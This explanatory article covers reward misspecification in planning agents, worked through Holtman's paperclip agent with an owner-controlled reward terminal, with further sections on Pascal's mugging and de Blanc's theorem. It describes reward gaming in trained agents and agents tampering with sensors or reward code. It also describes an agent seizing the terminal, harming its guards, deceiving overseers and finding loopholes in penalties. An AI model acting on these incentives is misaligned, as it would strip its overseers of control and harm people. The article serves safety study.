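# Misspecified reward functions and the incentive of planning agents to seek absurdly large rewards

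## How a planning agent turns a reward function into actions

A planning agent, or planner, predicts the outcome of each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step. Designers write the rule to represent a task, such as winning a game or delivering parcels, and the agent tries to make the total as large as it can. This works as long as doing the task well also earns the highest total, but sometimes an outcome the designers did not want scores higher. The reward function is then misspecified, and a planner using it may choose its actions to pursue a reward so large that it outweighs every other consideration. Most of the work on this problem is theory about idealised agents, while experiments on trained systems are a smaller, separate body of evidence.

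### From states to a planning world

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts to collect reward. At each step, the environment is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the reward function returns a number. This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. Its main simplifying assumption is that the next state depends on the current state and action, but not on anything earlier.

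*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its running example. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it. If the agent pushes one diamond into an empty goal area and leaves it there, it receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

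A planner also needs a world model, which a computer can use to generate sequences of events. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) introduces the idea with a game in which the player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. A simulator of this game picks a random number for each die and adds them, so it produces a 12 with probability 1 in 36, as the real game does.

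Most environments are more complex than two dice, so an agent has to learn a model of its environment. It records past states, actions and results, and its learning system uses that record to build a prediction function, which gives the probabilities of the next state for any state and action. Holtman combines the current state, the prediction function and the reward function into a planning world, a projection of the future inside the agent's own computer. The projection starts from the current state, uses the prediction function to predict what follows, and uses the reward function to score it. The agent works out which policy scores best in the planning world and performs that policy's first action in the real world. At the next step, it builds a new planning world and repeats the process.

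So the rewards that decide a planner's choice are predicted rewards. The real environment need never have paid them out.

### The choice rule

A plan usually has several possible results, and each result brings a series of rewards, so the planner needs a way to boil all this down to one number per plan. That number is the plan's expected utility:

U = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …]

R₀ is the reward at the current step, R₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. E stands for expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the act leads to each one. The planner computes U for every available policy and chooses the policy with the highest U.

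The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value, and a reward fifty steps away for about 0.5%. Discounting also keeps totals finite. Without it, an agent that receives 1 at every step forever would have an infinite total, and it could not rank two such plans by their totals. With γ = 0.9, the same endless stream adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

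For example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, and it has two steps left before it shuts down for the night. It can work the near shelf, which yields 4 parcels at each step. Or it can spend the first step driving to the far shelf, which yields nothing, and then at the second step deliver 10 parcels with probability 0.8 or find the shelf empty with probability 0.2.

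- Near shelf: 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6
- Far shelf: 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2

The robot works the near shelf only because of the delay, since without discounting the two plans would tie at 8. Small changes would reverse the choice. If the chance of finding parcels on the far shelf rises from 80% to 85%, that plan is worth 7.65 and wins. It also wins if the chance stays at 80% but the shelf holds 11 parcels, which makes the plan worth 7.92. Probability and size trade off at a fixed rate, and the rule has no separate penalty for risk. The one-in-five chance of getting nothing matters only because it lowers the average.

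Holtman notes that an exact search over all policies is usually intractable in realistic environments, so a working program uses a policy that performs reasonably well. The theory still mostly describes the exact maximiser, because the maximiser's behaviour follows from the definitions alone.

### Why only relative size matters

Suppose the warehouse raises the robot's reward from 1 to 1,000 per parcel. The near shelf is now worth 7,600 and the far shelf 7,200, so the robot still works the near shelf. Every reward in the sum is multiplied by 1,000, so every plan's utility is too, and the order of the plans doesn't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states more generally that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never affects which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's dynamics. Adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the order either.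 If 50 is added to the original utilities, the near shelf is worth 57.6 and the far shelf 57.2.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences among gambles obey four axioms, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. A utility of 7.6 therefore means nothing by itself, much as 20 degrees means little without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit.

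Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which plan the agent prefers if some plans end sooner than others. If all plans run forever, an extra 5 per step at γ = 0.9 adds 50 to each plan's total and leaves their ranking unchanged. But when plans differ in length, the longer ones collect the bonus more often, so a large enough bonus gives the agent a reason to prolong the task, and a large enough deduction gives it a reason to finish as fast as it can.

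Even a big reward at a single step can turn out to be idle. *Calculus on MDPs* describes potential shaping, a method that gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Take γ = 0.9 and a room with a potential of 1,000, in a building where every other place has a potential of 0. An agent that starts outside and walks in receives an extra 900. If it leaves at the next step, it pays 1,000, which after one step of discounting is exactly 900. If it stays, it pays 100 at every later step, and that endless stream of payments is also worth 900. Every route through the building nets zero, so the 900 at the door moves no decision at all. (This holds for endless plans with γ below 1 and potentials that stay within some limit. If the run stops while the agent is still in the room, some of the bonus is left over.)

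The agent's decisions depend on the differences between its plans' totals. In the warehouse, the two plans differ by 0.4. If the robot had a third option with a utility of 1,000, that option would beat the near shelf by 992.4, about 2,500 times the gap between the two shelves. Multiplying or dividing every reward by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the totals, leaves that ratio unchanged, so designers cannot fix the problem by choosing a smaller unit. A reward is "absurdly large" in the sense that it is far larger than the differences among the agent's other options.

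### When the highest score is the wrong outcome

Holtman gives a simple example of misspecification. The owners of an agent want it to maximise human happiness, but they cannot write happiness into a reward function, so they start with a rule that counts the smiling humans in the world. The agent finds the obvious loophole of putting people on smile-inducing drugs.

In the planning world, one plan improves people's lives, slowly and at some expense, and raises the count of smiles modestly. Another hands out the drug and raises the count by a great deal. The planner chooses the plan with the higher total. Its predictions may be accurate, since people who take the drug do smile. Holtman distinguishes this risk from the more familiar one of an agent that mispredicts the results of its actions. A better world model does not protect against the loophole and, if anything, helps the planner find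 it sooner. In Holtman's story, the owners correct the rule to count only smiling humans who are not on smile-inducing drugs, which closes that loophole but leaves any others open until somebody notices them.

Trained systems have run into the same kind of flaw. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent learns nothing if only success is rewarded, so developers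 commonly train on the game's score as well. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

### Planners and trained policies

The CoastRunners boat reached the lagoon by following a trained policy rather than by planning. A policy of this kind is a neural network that takes in the state of the game and outputs an action. In training, the network plays the game many times and is adjusted to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. After training, it can act with no reward function anywhere in the system. A planner instead uses a world model and a reward function to compute each action when it acts. In reinforcement learning, agents that act using a learned model are called model-based and those that act without one are called model-free, though hybrids exist. Holtman's agents are all model-based.

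A planner can act to get a reward that has never occurred, as long as its model predicts it, whereas a trained policy has been shaped only by rewards that occurred during training. This difference matters for very large rewards.

A system's behaviour does not always show whether it computes a reward internally. Holtman points out that for any policy, one can define a reward function that the policy maximises perfectly, by giving 1 when the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Calling a system a reward maximiser therefore tells us very little unless we also specify which reward it maximises and whether anything inside the system computes it. A proof about planners does not settle whether trained policies come to pursue reward, which has to be tested by experiment.

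### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

An agent could increase a count of smiles by giving people a drug that makes them smile or by interfering with the counting. To separate these two cases, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. A physical process produces the observed reward, typically using a program that implements the reward function, sensors that feed it information, and possibly a channel through which people can update it. An agent with enough influence over its environment can act on any of these.

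Suppose cameras count smiles and a program adds up the reward. If the agent hands out a drug that makes people smile, the cameras and the program both work correctly, but the rule for giving reward is flawed. This is called exploiting, or gaming, the reward function. If the agent hangs photographs of smiling crowds in front of the cameras, it corrupts the reward function's input. If it rewrites the program to return a billion, it corrupts the function itself. Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" only for corrupting the input or the function, not for gaming.

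Holtman gives a parallel example in which a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to input registers in the agent's computer, where the reward function reads it. A planner can raise the reading by making paperclips, by altering the sensor to send higher numbers, or by altering the computer so that higher numbers appear in the registers directly. Nothing in the planning world marks making paperclips as the intended method. Altering the computer could also break any safety software running on it.

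"Incentive" here means what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal, which they define without reference to desire or temptation. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Tampering often meets both conditions.

Researchers define "reward hacking" in different ways. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses "reward hacking" and "gaming" for exploiting misspecified objectives, and "wireheading" or "tampering" for directly manipulating the reward channel. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats tampering as the most studied form of reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases involving flawed scoring rules and cases involving environments with bugs or missing constraints. They call the boundary fuzzy because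 rules and environment jointly specify a task.

Some cases are hard to classify. In certain versions of Super Mario, a sequence of moves triggers a bug that lets the player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Although each button press is ordinary play, Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering, which seems right because the score would no longer depend on how well anyone played.

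The distinction also affects how large a reward can get. Not every misspecified rule has a ceiling, but the smile-counting rule does, because a correct count can't exceed the number of people alive. A program that the agent has rewritten can return any number that fits in the computer's memory.

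## Why a reward of 10^10000 beats making paperclips

The number 10^10000 is a 1 followed by ten thousand zeros. An ordinary computer can store it exactly in about 4 kilobytes, and a reward function that returns it at every step takes one line of code. Holtman builds the standard example of an inflated reward around this number. The agent in the example is a planner that makes paperclips, and its owners can change its reward function while it runs.

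### The terminal and the two actions

People are unlikely to write a good reward function on the first try, so Holtman gives the owners an input terminal, a device that holds the current reward function and keeps sending it to the agent's computer. When the owners find a loophole, they enter a better function. The terminal may also have an emergency stop button, which sends a function the owners wrote in advance to make the agent stop.

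For this to work, the agent has to look up its reward function afresh at every step. Its reward at step t is

Rₜ = iₜ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here iₜ is the function that the terminal sends at step t, xₜ is the state of everything else in the environment, and xₜ₊₁ is that state one step later. The formula itself contains nothing about paperclips. Holtman calls this design the factual input terminal agent. It is "factual" because its planning world copies how the terminal really works. The agent learns to predict both the terminal's signal and the rest of the environment, including how its own actions affect each.

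At the start, the terminal holds a function that counts the new paperclips made in a step. The agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or it can go to the terminal and enter a function that returns 10^10000 whatever happens. Holtman compares the two actions over two steps, which at γ = 0.9 gives these figures:

| | Make paperclips | Enter the new function |
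|---|---|---|
| Function in force at step 0 | Counts new paperclips | Counts new paperclips |
| Reward at step 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Function in force at step 1 | Counts new paperclips | Returns 10^10000 |
| Reward at step 1 | At most 10 | 10^10000 |
| Utility | At most 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 0 + 0.9 × 10^10000 = 9 × 10^9999 |

At step 0 the agent is using the terminal and makes no paperclips. The old reward function still applies, so it earns 0. The new function applies from step 1. The agent calculates a value of 19 for making paperclips and 9 × 10^9999 for entering the new function, so it enters the new function.

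Planning further ahead doesn't make paperclips the better choice. If the agent plans for an endless future, making paperclips forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and entering the new function at once is worth 9 × 10^10000. Making one last batch of paperclips and going to the terminal a step later is worth only 10 + 8.1 × 10^10000. The agent would gain ten paperclips but lose 9 × 10^9999 in reward from the new function. Holtman therefore concludes that the agent has a very strong incentive to take control of the terminal as soon as possible.

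### Where the calculation goes wrong

The agent correctly predicts that if it enters the new function, the terminal will hold that function and the reward will be 10^10000. The mistake is in the reward formula, which values step 1 by whichever function the terminal will hold at that step. The owners meant the agent to follow the functions that they enter, but the formula has no term for who entered a function, and the signal is the same whether a person or the agent's robot arm typed it.

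The paperclip plan wins if both plans are scored with the original paperclip function. An agent that spends step 0 at the terminal makes no paperclips then and at most 10 at step 1, which count as 9 after discounting. An agent that makes paperclips throughout scores 19. Holtman's safer redesign depends on this reversal, because it scores the whole future with the present function.

AI safety researchers have often argued that a capable agent would protect its utility function from change, because an agent with different goals would do less for the present ones. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) distinguishes two functions to explain why a paperclip-making agent would still replace the function that rewards paperclips. The container reward function is part of the agent and never changes. It makes the agent's planning system use whatever reward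 function the terminal holds. The payload reward function is the one the terminal holds at the moment, such as the paperclip count.

The agent maximises the container function, and it made paperclips only because the terminal rewarded them. A drive to protect its goals would therefore protect the container. Holtman had shown in earlier work that designers can build an agent in which this drive applies fully to the container and not to the payload. The new payload scores far higher on the container function, and the agent can adopt it without changing its goal.

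### How small a chance is enough

So far the takeover has been certain to work. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, and that the agent earns nothing at either step if it fails. The takeover is then worth p × 9 × 10^9999, and the agent prefers it whenever

p > 19 / (9 × 10^9999) ≈ 2 × 10^-9999

This threshold is lower than the probability of a fair coin landing heads 33,000 times in a row. With an endless future, it falls to about 1 × 10^-9999, because the agent would collect the new reward for longer.

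Holtman's own illustration uses a much larger probability. If people try to keep the agent away from the terminal, it will fight them even if it predicts only a 1% chance of winning. In the two-step calculation, a 1% chance lowers the value of the takeover from 9 × 10^9999 to 9 × 10^9997, which is still far more than the safe alternative's value of 19.

With a 1% chance of success, the reward doesn't even need to be absurdly large. If the new function returned 2,000 per step, that chance would be worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 18, and the agent would make paperclips. At 2,200 per step, it would be worth 19.8, and the agent would attempt the takeover. In general, if honest work is worth C and the new function returns H at step 1, the agent attempts the takeover when p is greater than C/(γH). An agent that can write its own function can make up for poor odds by choosing a larger H. Pascal's mugging,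 a thought experiment about a stranger who promises a vast reward, relies on the same tradeoff between probability and size.

If the terminal accepts numbers of any size, the agent has no best plan, because for every reward function it could enter, another returns more. Holtman's 2020 proofs avoid this problem by assuming that rewards are bounded, which also keeps the infinite sums from diverging. The two-action example avoids it by offering the agent only one replacement function.

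The threshold also assumes that the paperclip plan has no chance of leading to the huge reward. In a realistic model it would have some chance, since an owner might enter the new function by mistake or as a joke. If one plan's chance of ending with that function in the terminal is higher than another's by even 10^-9000, the agent will prefer it regardless of how many paperclips either plan makes, so the number of paperclips matters only when the chances are almost exactly equal.

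### Why penalties for harm do not deter the agent

An obvious response is to make harmful behaviour expensive. In *Safely Controlling the AGI Agent Reward Function*, a post from February 2021, Holtman imagines 500 people guarding the terminal and a starting reward function that subtracts something for every person harmed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the penalty is a million per person. If the agent harms all 500 guards during step 0 and then enters the new function, its utility is

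−500 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 10^10000 = 9 × 10^9999 − 500,000,000

This is still vastly more than 19, so the agent can accept the penalty and doesn't need to find a way around it. The penalty would have to be about 1.8 × 10^9997 per person to change the decision. The penalty is also part of the payload function, so it disappears when the agent replaces that function, and from step 1 onwards harming people doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

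The owners could deter the agent from a takeover worth 9 × 10^10000 by raising the penalty to 10^10001, but only if 10^10000 were the largest reward it could enter. *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about threatening a superintelligence with a very large punishment for taking over its reward function. Once it had taken over, it could give itself a reward larger than any punishment its makers had set. In the post's scenario, it converts the universe into a giant calculating device to hold the number.

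Very large penalties also cause problems. Holtman describes an agent that runs a car factory and whose computer is in a separate building. Its reward function includes a penalty if anything enters the space around the computer. If that penalty were arbitrarily huge, a sufficiently capable agent would stop making cars and put all its resources into protecting the computer against natural disasters and human attackers. With a penalty of 10^10001, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a break-in carries an expected penalty of 10^9992, far more than any number of cars could be worth. The agent might also endanger people who had no intention of attacking anything.

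### Loopholes in the penalty

Even if the owners find a penalty large enough to deter an open takeover, the agent can still gain the full reward by taking over without triggering the penalty. Holtman (2020) considers penalty terms designed to detect and suppress manipulation of the people who use the terminal, but rejects them as the main defence because an agent with infinite utility at stake would be very motivated to find loopholes.

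This argument works even with finite rewards. Suppose the agent estimates that if it stops making paperclips and searches for 1,000 steps, it has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a loophole that lets it install the new function. Discounting over 1,000 steps divides the reward by about 10^46, and the low probability of success divides it by another million. The search is still worth about 10^9949, compared with 100 for making paperclips forever. With γ = 0.9, this agent is very short-sighted in ordinary tasks, but it would stop making paperclips for more than 218,000 steps if it were sure of installing the new function at the end.

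How easily an agent finds a loophole in a penalty depends on what the penalty is meant to detect. Some kinds of damage can be sensed reasonably well. For example, designers can discourage a robot from breaking a vase by subtracting reward when a sensor detects a broken vase. They could also use video analysis to detect a robot restraining someone who is walking towards the terminal. But the agent could deceive that person, or persuade them that no update is needed. Holtman argues that any tractable definition of unwanted manipulation would have loopholes, and that nobody can build a sensor that clearly detects it.

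A penalty can fail even without a loophole, because the planner weights it by the predicted probability of incurring it. In another of Holtman's thought experiments, the car factory agent paints pink polka dots on one of its robots and sends it into the computer building to inject false production figures. The building's sensors would detect the robot, but the agent's learning system has no data on robots with polka dots and wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance of triggering the penalty at each step. A penalty of a million therefore lowers the agent's expected reward by only 270 per step. Holtman considers this failure very unlikely, since a commercially viable learning system should predict better.

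### The same incentive with a fixed reward function

Removing the terminal doesn't solve the problem. In the paperclip sensor example from the previous section, Holtman keeps the reward function fixed, but the agent tampers with the sensor or the input registers so that the reported number becomes 10^10000.

The reward function reads the number at the end of each step. If the tampering takes one step and succeeds, the agent gets the reward for it in that same step, so it doesn't have to give up an immediate reward as it did at the terminal. Over two steps, successful tampering is worth 10^10000 + 0.9 × 10^10000 = 1.9 × 10^10000, while honest work is still worth 19. The agent prefers tampering whenever its chance of success exceeds 10^-9999. Holtman again says a 1% chance would leave tampering very attractive.

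In the terminal example, the agent would have rejected the takeover if it had scored the future with the paperclip function. Here the agent does score the future with its present function, but tampering still scores higher. The function's input is a reading that is supposed to track paperclips, and it stops tracking them after the tampering. As a remedy, Holtman proposes a limit on how high a reading can count, which would reduce what the agent could gain.

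Physical security can make tampering harder. In Holtman's car factory, a long cable carries the production count from a sensor to a computer, and the agent could dig up the cable and feed in false data. Strong encryption between the sensor and the computer would block this, but the agent could still attack either device or stage fake scenes in front of the sensor. Each measure lowers the chance of success, some perhaps greatly, but with a reward of 10^10000, even a drop from 1% to one in a trillion would not change the agent's decision.

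The agent may also damage its own computer in the process. In the planning world, its actions come directly from the plan it is considering, not from a simulation of its computer choosing them. The agent is therefore mostly indifferent to what happens to the parts of the computer between the input and output registers. It could break those parts to reach the input registers, expecting to keep acting and collecting reward, when in reality the computer might crash.

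### What happens in real computer arithmetic

These calculations treat 10^10000 as an ordinary number, but many programs couldn't, because they store quantities like rewards in double precision, a 64-bit format whose largest finite value is about 1.8 × 10^308. A larger result overflows, and by default the computer replaces it with a special value that stands for infinity.

Infinity multiplied by 0.9, or by any positive probability, is still infinity. Subtracting 500 million for the harmed guards also leaves infinity. A takeover with a 99% chance of success therefore ties with one that has a 1% chance. The paperclip plan also ties if the program gives it any chance of ending with the new function in the terminal. Holtman's definitions require the planner to break ties consistently but do not specify which plan should win, so the choice might depend on the order in which the program lists its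 plans.

The threshold of 2 × 10^-9999 is too small for double precision, which rounds it to zero. Multiplying infinity by zero gives a special value, "not a number", and so does subtracting an infinite penalty from an infinite reward. A program that compares plans by score can't rank a plan whose score is "not a number".

Overflow can make an agent erratic, but it doesn't make the agent safe. If the terminal rejected any function whose values overflow, the agent could enter one that returns 10^300, which double precision can represent. The two-step threshold would then be about 2 × 10^-299, still far below any probability that matters in practice. Penalties would deter the agent even less than in exact arithmetic, because double precision keeps only about 16 significant digits. Near 10^300, neighbouring numbers are more than 10^284 apart, so subtracting 500 million from 9 × 10^299 changes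 nothing. The computer would give the plan that harms 500 people the same score as one that harms nobody. A program can avoid overflow by using arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which gives each number as much memory as it needs. The original calculation with 10^10000 then holds exactly.

### What the argument assumes

Holtman derives the agent's behaviour from its definition, so the conclusion applies to a real system only if that system resembles the definition in certain ways. One requirement is that the agent's planning world includes the terminal's signal, or the sensor's reading, as something its actions can change. Holtman acknowledges in the 2020 paper that this might not happen. A learning system's predictions might amount to a firm belief that no physical attack can subvert the agent's computer, in which case the agent would have no incentive to attack it.

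The agent doesn't need to have received a huge reward before, because its planning world can run the new function and find the number. A model-free agent can't find rewards this way. In the discussion under *New paper*, the 2020 post announcing this work, Holtman describes an agent that uses Q-learning, a common model-free method, as doing more of what earlier versions of itself did when they received high reward. Such an agent might well use a tampering option, but only if its past experience indicates one.

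The agent must also be able to predict the effects of its actions. Holtman asks only for reasonable predictions, and for this decision they can be very rough. An agent that puts its chance of success at one in a billion when the true chance is 50% will still try. If it instead overestimates its chance and the attempt is hopeless, the people guarding the terminal will still have to deal with it. The agent will keep making paperclips only if its model rules out success almost completely.

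Finally, the agent must choose the highest-scoring plan. A practical planner searches only some of the possible plans, and if it never considers going to the terminal, it makes paperclips. Once it does consider the terminal, the difference in value is too large for ordinary estimation errors to change its choice. A planner that looks only one step ahead also ignores the terminal, because making paperclips gives a reward of 10 in that step and going to the terminal gives 0. But it would still tamper with the paperclip sensor, because the false reading raises its reward within the same step.

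## Promises of vast reward and the problem of small probabilities

The paperclip agent gets its huge reward by rewriting its own reward function. An agent that maximises expected utility can also go wrong without any tampering, if someone promises it a huge reward. Unless the agent is certain that the promise is false, it has to give it some weight, and a large enough promised reward can outweigh almost any doubt. Decision theorists have studied gambles of this kind since the eighteenth century, mostly with humans in mind, and every solution they have proposed has implications that many of them find hard to accept.

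### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything a person could gain on Earth. Critics often blame this conclusion on the infinite reward. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells a story in which every number is finite. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with ten times as much. Pascal refuses because he gives the mugger about a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal refuses again because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100.

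The mugger now claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal puts this at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. Pascal also maximises expected utility, values every extra day of happy life equally and puts no limit on the total. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10^16 happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 10^18:

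10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99

Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 happy days.

While they were haggling over money, Pascal trusted the mugger less as the offers grew. He lost this protection when he gave a single probability for every possible promise, because the mugger could then promise enough to outweigh it. As with the paperclip agent's takeover, an agent accepts the gamble whenever the probability of success is greater than the utility it gives up divided by the promised utility V. An agent is safe from every such offer only if this probability falls at least as fast as 1/V, so that a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less believable.

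### How a promise can grow faster than doubt

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the blog post that gave the problem its name, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that probabilities do not fall this fast under Solomonoff induction, a standard way of assigning them. Solomonoff induction formalizes Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^-n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that implements it. Because only length matters, a short program that runs for trillions of years and fills a galaxy with memory chips has the same starting probability as an equally short program that stops at once.

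Suppose that a mugger's story, including a promise of 10^10 happy days, takes 1,000 bits to describe. Its probability is about 10^-301. Adding a digit to the exponent in the promise takes about 3.3 more bits, which makes the story ten times less likely.

| Happy days promised | Probability | Expected happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 10^-301 | 10^-291 |
| 10^100 | 10^-302 | 10^-202 |
| 10^1000 | 10^-303 | 10^697 |
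| 10^10000 | 10^-304 | 10^9696 |

Adding three zeros to the exponent turns a worthless offer into one too valuable for the agent to refuse. The mugger needs a number that is both huge and quick to describe, and most large numbers are not quick to describe. A thousand-digit number with no pattern in its digits takes about a thousand digits' worth of bits to describe, so the probability of the promise being kept falls roughly as fast as the promised reward grows.

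Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 means 3^27, which is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3^3^3...) about 7.6 trillion levels high. Adding a fourth arrow repeats the step from two arrows to three on a far larger scale. A very short program can still compute 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability hardly makes the number smaller.

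A person would probably dismiss the threat by instinct. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that calculates probabilities in this way would lack that instinct unless its designers built it in. He offers no solution in the post that he finds satisfactory.

### Doubting larger promises more

One reply is that the mugger's story has no bearing on what Pascal should do. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely, since the mugger might just as well kill people only if paid. These possibilities would cancel only if they were exactly equally likely. Another commenter answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a difference of one part in 10^1000 would decide the matter.

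In a comment, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a more systematic reply, which was to assume that situations in which many people get hurt have little to do with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. One way to make this exact is to note that if one person controls the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. A stranger's claim to be that person then starts with a probability of at most about 1/N. This probability falls fast enough to offset any increase in N, so the expected number of lives at stake is at most about N × 1/N = 1.

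The penalty also makes some true claims impossible to believe. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that an agent using it would have to reject a theory on which it could affect vastly many people, even with otherwise overwhelming evidence for the theory. To overcome a penalty of 1 in 10^80, the agent needs evidence strong enough to double the odds about 266 times, which is possible in principle. With a penalty of 1 in 3^^^^3, it could watch the mugger perform miracles for a lifetime and still not believe him. The penalty would also need to cover more than numbers of people, because Bostrom's mugger promises extra days of life to Pascal alone.

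Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should shrink extraordinary estimates towards what they would have expected beforehand. Suppose the values of actions follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates one action's value at X. If the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also X, the standard formula for combining it with the prior expectation gives an adjusted value of X/(1 + X²). The adjusted value peaks at 0.5 for an estimate of 1, then falls as the estimate grows, to about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and about 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000.

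This result depends on the bell curve, which gives almost no probability to values thousands of standard deviations from the centre. Some real quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, reach extremes far more often than they would under a bell curve. The probabilities in Solomonoff induction fall even more slowly. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore works against the mugger only if the agent has already rejected the kind of starting probabilities that caused the problem, and the agent needs a reason to reject them.

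### The St Petersburg game and de Blanc's theorem

Huge possible payoffs cause trouble even when nobody doubts the offer. In the St Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player receives 2^n. Bernoulli's version paid in money, but here the payoffs are in units of utility. The expected utility is

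½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so the game has infinite expected utility. A player who maximises expected utility would give up any finite amount to play, although half of all games pay only 2 units and every game pays a finite amount. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) also describes the "Petrograd" game, which always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game. Petrograd is obviously better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expected utilities does not rank it higher.

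A person can refuse to play the St Petersburg game. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that some agents face a similar sum whatever they do. The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment is an unknown function. The agent picks a whole number as input and gets a whole number as output, and so far it has tried only finitely many inputs.
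- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its results so far. These probabilities can shrink along the list of all programs, but no faster than some rate that a computer could calculate.
- The agent's utility function gives each output a number. In absolute value, this number is always at least as large as the value of some computable function that has no upper limit.

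Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined because the sum used to calculate it does not converge. For a computable utility function, expected utilities exist if and only if the function is bounded, meaning its values stay within fixed limits.

The proof starts from a list of all computer programs and one untried input. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for that input, leaving out programs that never finish. B rises above any given computable function infinitely often. If some computable function stayed above B from some point on, one could write a program that computes this function, finds its own place n in the list and outputs a number larger than B(n), which contradicts the definition of B.

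de Blanc then turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis agrees with every result the agent has seen, but on new inputs it gives an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. A computer can carry out this conversion, so the probabilities of these hypotheses also shrink no faster than a computable rate. The records outrun that rate infinitely often, and each time they do, the probability multiplied by the size of the utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge.

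The St Petersburg sum also diverges, since each of its terms is exactly 1. But somebody has to offer the St Petersburg game, while the huge terms in de Blanc's sum come from the agent's own hypotheses and appear in every option it hasn't tried. If some of these terms are positive and others negative, the sum doesn't tend to either positive or negative infinity. Unlike Pascal, whom a mugger can talk into a bad choice, this agent has no ranking of its choices at all.

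Making long programs less likely does not help as long as the penalty is computable. The theorem would still hold if an agent replaced 2^-n with a penalty as steep as 1 in 10^(10^n). A penalty like Hanson's can avoid the theorem by dividing each hypothesis's probability by the size of the payoff. The probabilities can then fall faster than any computable rate, which breaks the theorem's second condition, but the agent then can't learn about very large payoffs that are real.

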